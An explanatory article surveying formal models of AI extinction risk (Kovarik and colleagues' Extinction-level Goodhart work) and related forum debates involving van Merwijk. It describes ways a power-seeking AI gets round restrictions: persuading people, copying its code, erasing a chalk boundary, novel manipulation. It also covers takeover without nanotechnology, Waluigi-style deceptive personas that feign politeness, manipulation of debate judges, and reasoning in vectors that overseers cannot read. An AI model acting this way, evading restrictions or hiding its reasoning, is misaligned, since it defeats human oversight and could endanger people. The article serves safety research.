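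Incentive concepts have had some practical use. Carey cites a toy model in which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues scored a recommender in a way that ignored its effects on users' preferences, and found that it changed those preferences less. Carey suggests that future work should start with a safety problem, such as keeping a system under control, and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

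The most awkward problem may be deciding what counts as the agent. The 2025 paper credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as an agent that maximizes reward, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the diagram treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on the future state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and any harm it does is just as finely tuned to its objective.

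## Formal models of extinction risk, and his forum arguments

In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Vojtech Kovarik, van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson asked what a formal model would have to contain to address whether an AI pursuing the wrong goal could kill everyone. An influence diagram is useful only to someone who already knows which variables matter, and nobody has a list of them for this question. Kovarik worked with van Merwijk at the Carnegie Mellon lab, and Mattsson was in the university's philosophy department.

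### Goodhart's law taken to the extreme

The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get higher marks without better-educated pupils. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original version, which is that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control.

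Kovarik and colleagues consider a much stronger claim. Their weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law holds that almost any goal people could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. They call it weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimization and leaves open how much optimization would be dangerous, which could differ for each goal. A "quantitative version" would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause disaster and how this depends on the goal. In *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of forum posts on the same ideas, Kovarik points out that someone can accept a weak version and still be sceptical about AI risk if they expect real systems never to optimize that hard.

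The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and deliberately defines it loosely. It covers only cases where someone accidentally builds or deploys an agent with the wrong goals, and assumes that this agent can optimize without limit, which avoids forecasting what future systems will be able to do. The stated reason for using theory is that experiments are a bad way to test the hypothesis. Nobody should test whether AI causes extinction unless they are already confident that it doesn't, and even indirect experiments typically require powerful AI, which would add to the risk if there is one.

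### The rocket and the Moon

The paper explains its method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointed at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away.

An accurate forecast of the flight might require calculus, which neither of them knows, but they can assess Bob's argument with a much cruder model. It must include the direction of the rocket and of the Moon, let the Moon move, and give the time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position. A model with a stationary Moon is therefore useless for this purpose, however good it is otherwise. These features are necessary but not sufficient, since a model could have all three and still leave out the Moon's diameter. Even a good model would settle only whether Bob's argument works, because the rocket could still land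 for reasons neither of them has discussed.

### Four steps and their conditions

The argument for extinction has four steps, and each gives a condition that a model must meet to be any use in assessing it.

| Step of the argument | What a model therefore needs | A model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because ideas such as happiness are hard to ground in physics | Concepts that people care about must not be basic parts of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
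| An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment, because almost anything can serve as a resource | The agent must be able to change or dismantle virtually anything | Gather Town, a site for virtual conferences whose objects do nothing |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings | Some outcomes must represent human extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
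| Restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough, because the world offers many ways around them | At least one of four ways around restrictions must exist | A hypothetical model of Earth inside the game Minecraft |

An AI whose goal is to maximize the number of smiling people might score best by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling people. The pictures are harmless, but making them could mean dismantling much of the Earth. People would object, so the AI would have a reason to get rid of them first.

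The paper illustrates the last step with a power-seeking robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, which a model can represent only if it includes other agents that respond flexibly. It could copy its code to a nearby computer, if the model allows copying. It could rub out the chalk, if the model represents the restriction as a physical part of the world. Or it could find a way to manipulate people that its designers had never thought of, which requires a model with dynamics unknown to the designers.

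Kovarik and colleagues show that none of the four conditions in the table is redundant by describing, for each one, an environment that fails it but meets the other three. They also require that any argument use a model chosen mainly because it represents its subject reasonably accurately. Chess, for example, is a fine model of the game itself but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

### Why the risk might be invisible

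A rigorous theoretical argument also needs a model that people can solve. By the paper's standard, a model qualifies if an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal of interest and prove it near-optimal. Toy problems and some forms of poker meet this condition. The real world meets all the other conditions but fails this one, as would a perfect simulation of it.

Every condition from the argument makes a model harder to solve. If a world has 100 parts and an agent can leave each one intact or dismantle it, there are 2^100 possible states, which is more than 10^30. An analyst could treat the parts one at a time if they were independent. But people in the model have to depend on their surroundings, and the agent needs some way around its restrictions, perhaps by persuading those people. The parts then affect each other, so the analyst can no longer treat them separately.

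The authors suggest in their subtitle that the risk may be "invisible to science", because models that capture the argument may be too complex for proofs, and experiments may require the dangerous systems themselves. If so, current methods might be unable to reveal the danger even if it were real.

This inference has several gaps. The authors suggest that a model meeting all the conditions may have to be unsolvable, but they don't prove it. They also derive the conditions from a single argument, which they call representative but not necessarily the best. They expect other arguments to lead to similar conditions. This is plausible for the first two steps, since most stories about a misaligned agent involve a faulty goal and a reason to interfere with the world, but it is less clear for the fourth. They expect a similar analysis of systemic risks, such as a world growing too chaotic for anyone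 to steer, to give somewhat different conditions.

Their conclusion allows that the question may split into parts that researchers can study with manageable models. The paper cites some existing work of this kind, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who formalized how leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic, and by Alex Turner, who formalized power-seeking. Van Merwijk's influence diagrams could help with the second step, since researchers can use them to test whether an agent has any reason to control a given variable. Combining the parts is difficult because a step that holds in one simple model may fail in a model that includes the other steps. But the argument needs all four steps, so a convincing case against any one of them would defeat it.

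Less extreme forms of Goodhart's law can be observed. Leo Gao and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, measured how much it affected one machine-learning system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that trained models do not reliably pursue the objective their developers specify, and that this objective is usually only a proxy for what the developers want. It cites mathematical results showing that the resulting gap can cause significant failures under strong optimization. The step from significant failures to extinction remains hard to study.

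Designers might also keep correcting the goal with human feedback instead of setting it in advance. Kovarik and colleagues think such methods have significant promise but don't remove the problem, because a system trained indefinitely on human feedback is in effect maximizing human approval, and it could pursue that goal to the extreme too.

The paper better supports a more limited conclusion, that the lack of a rigorous model is only weak evidence that AI is safe. Kovarik hopes advocates will use this point, since quite a few people are sceptical of AI risk because nobody can describe the threat rigorously. He also conjectures, with some caveats, that Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is false in any environment simple enough to analyse formally. If so, a reassuring proof about a simple environment would be little guide to the real world. But none of this is evidence for the risk, because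 if researchers would find no proof whether or not the danger is real, finding none should barely change anyone's opinion.

### Replies to the paper

Kovarik announced the paper on the discussion site LessWrong in a post also called *Extinction Risks from AI*, where two commenters objected to the focus on extinction. One thought it an odd outcome to study, because whether literally everyone dies may depend on things like whether aliens would pay an AI for copies of human minds, and suggested using a catastrophe in which AI probably kills more than a billion people instead. Kovarik answered that people could survive that and still control the future, which was not the kind of case he had in mind. He also said that the paper's ideas don't depend on the choice of outcome, because it aims to find out what a model needs, not whether the argument succeeds.

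The other commenter said that the paper had missed a condition. An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive if a neighbouring AI offered it resources to do so. A model without such bargains can't be used to assess whether disruption leads to extinction, just as one with a stationary Moon can't be used to assess Bob's argument. The criticism is fair, although the paper never claimed that its list was complete. It also slightly strengthens the authors' main worry, because another condition would make a suitable model even more complex.

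### Overpowering humanity without nanotechnology

The 2024 paper assumes unlimited optimization, but in a forum comment van Merwijk asked for an argument that an AI could become that powerful. He was responding to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a moderately fast connection to the world would have little difficulty gaining overpowering capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. Van Merwijk wanted an argument that did not depend on nanotechnology or on more computing power than exists. He was wary, for example, of arguments that need intractably detailed simulations. He did not deny Yudkowsky's claim, but said he was "somewhat dissatisfied" and called his comment a "partial honest reaction".

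Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a country wanting to stop others from building dangerous AI would have to protect its own project from attack and keep destroying new AI chips for years. He assumed that Yudkowsky focused on nanotechnology partly because it is general enough for tasks like these. This explanation doesn't provide the argument van Merwijk had asked for.

One could try to build such an argument from ordinary machines. An AI with a solar-powered chip and a remotely controlled robot might build more robots and salvage more chips until it no longer needed people. This argument doesn't require nanotechnology, but it is unclear how much computing power the AI would need to plan and run all this. In *How are compute assets distributed in the world?*, van Merwijk asked what share of the world's computing power was in personal computers, large companies, major cities and supercomputers.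 He estimated his own computing power at about 10^13 calculations per second. The post doesn't mention takeover, but the answer would help show how much computing power an AI could obtain, and from whom.

### Can a chatbot get stuck in a bad persona?

Van Merwijk's most precise forum argument is about chatbots. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, described a language model as a mixture of all the characters who might have produced the text so far. A polite assistant could be a genuinely polite character, which Nardo calls a "luigi", or a rebellious one pretending to be polite, a "waluigi". A rude line rules out the luigi, but the waluigi always remains possible because it can be polite too. Nardo concluded that in a long enough conversation, the model would eventually become the waluigi and stay that way, and cited as evidence conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot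 became hostile and stayed hostile.

"It seems to me like this informal argument is a bit suspect," van Merwijk replied. He imagined two programs that print strings of bits, one printing 0 or 1 at random and the other printing only zeros. The all-zeros program represents the luigi. A perfect reasoner starts out thinking each program equally likely. Like Nardo's model, it produces text by drawing each new bit from its current mixture of the two programs and then updating its beliefs.

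The first bit is 0 with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4. If it is 0, belief in "all zeros" rises to ½ ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. If it is 1, that belief falls to 0. The average belief after one bit is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, its starting value, because the small chance of a large drop balances the larger chance of a modest rise.

The process can still go on for ever without a collapse. The probability that the first n bits are all 0 is

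(1 + 2^−n)/2

which approaches 1/2 as n grows. A 1 remains possible at every step, but with each 0 it becomes less likely, falling from 1/4 at the first bit to 1/6 at the second and 1/10 at the third. These chances shrink so fast that they never add up to certainty. Nardo's argument had overlooked that good behaviour is evidence of a good character. Another commenter made the same point with almost the same example.

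Nardo agreed that the original argument was "sloppy". For a perfect reasoner with unlimited memory, the average belief has to stay constant. But a language model can take in only a limited stretch of text, its context window, so it eventually loses access to old evidence of good behaviour. Van Merwijk had already raised this possibility and thought it unlikely to be the explanation, because context windows were fairly big.

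The calculations partly support him. With a window of ten bits, the reasoner's belief in the random program never falls below 1/1025, so the next bit always has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being 1, and a 1 will eventually appear. With a window of 100 bits, the chance can fall to about 1 in 2.5 × 10^30, too low for anyone ever to see a 1. But this protection depends on the random program outputting a 1 half the time. If a bad persona slips only once in a thousand lines, a thousand good lines lower the belief in it only from 50% to about 27%, so a large window protects much less. Nardo suspected that training had already removed the personas that slip often and left the deceptive ones.

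Forgetting doesn't by itself make a bad persona permanent either. In the two-program example, ten zeros in a row would push an earlier 1 out of a ten-bit window, and "all zeros" would become believable again. One commenter avoided this problem by assuming that a waluigi, once exposed, stops pretending. Reports from users were mixed. One user said that in stories written by ChatGPT, an AI character often took over the world by force but then became benevolent about half the time. Nardo later withdrew the claim that the change was inevitable, noting that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word for ever.

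In a separate exchange, van Merwijk told Abram Demski that, as far as he remembered, bad personas appeared sooner than forgetting alone would explain, though he said he might be mistaken. Demski had never seen this and suspected the quick examples were cherry-picked. Nardo answered that a bad persona can appear immediately even with unlimited memory, and that forgetting affects only whether it stays. The two-program example is consistent with this, since a 1 has a one in four chance of appearing immediately.

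### Models that imitate many people

Nardo assumes that a language model contains a collection of characters. In *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, van Merwijk and Joar Skalse, another co-author of the 2019 paper, listed five hypotheses about what a model learns when it imitates text by very many people. They had spent less than an hour on them and thought each was "probably" wrong.

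At one extreme, the model holds a separate copy of each person or subculture and uses the one that fits the prompt. Further training could then produce only a slightly different person. A second possibility is that the model holds a continuous range of types of people, with knowledge and skills tied to each type. This would also make it hard to train the model into something superhuman. Van Merwijk had earlier suggested that the model has a general superhuman ability, plus a table of constraints that limit this ability so that it imitates particular people.

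Under the other two hypotheses, the model has a superhuman understanding of people. In one, it reasons about what the writer of a text knows and believes. It could then write convincingly as a Zen Buddhist Trump supporter even if every Trump supporter in its training data was Christian. Further training might lead it to imagine a writer who knows everything and plans perfectly, which would bring out abilities that no real writer had. In the other, the model thinks about history or mathematics directly, as a person would, and separately about what a given character would say.

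These models could produce similar text but respond very differently to the same further training. The 2019 paper made a related point about mesa-optimizers, whose behaviour may not reveal the algorithm that produces it. The post proposes no experiment to tell the five apart.

### Debate, and reasoning without words

Van Merwijk also questioned an argument about AI safety by debate, a method in which two AI systems give competing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Joe Collman worried that a system could win by ignoring the question and offering something more useful. Van Merwijk thought the main claim quite likely but found the specific arguments for it suspicious. He argued that a judge can use the information in both answers whichever one wins, so the judge has no direct reason to choose an answer because its information is useful. Collman agreed, but said that a judge might still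 have good reasons to reward such an answer occasionally. It would then be hard to tell whether the judge had made a principled exception or been manipulated by the system.

In *Datapoint median 10 AI x risk mentioned on Dutch public TV* (2023), van Merwijk reported that a science communicator had said on a Dutch talk show that AI might end humanity. The guest cited a study in which half of AI researchers gave this a 10% probability, but misstated the result as "of 50% of researchers, 10% believes it will". Van Merwijk corrected the figure and wasn't sure whether the guest was confused or had misspoken.

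Van Merwijk predicted that "something like" Coconut, a method from Meta, will perform much better than written reasoning in the long run, though "perhaps not in this time-frame". Many language models work through a problem in written steps before they answer. With Coconut, the model instead feeds its internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, back in as its next input without turning them into words. Van Merwijk gave no date and no measure of "much better", so he could still be right even though models still reason in writing. His prediction is about performance and doesn't address the main safety drawback of Coconut's approach, which is that people can read written reasoning to check what a system is planning but can't read vectors in the same way.
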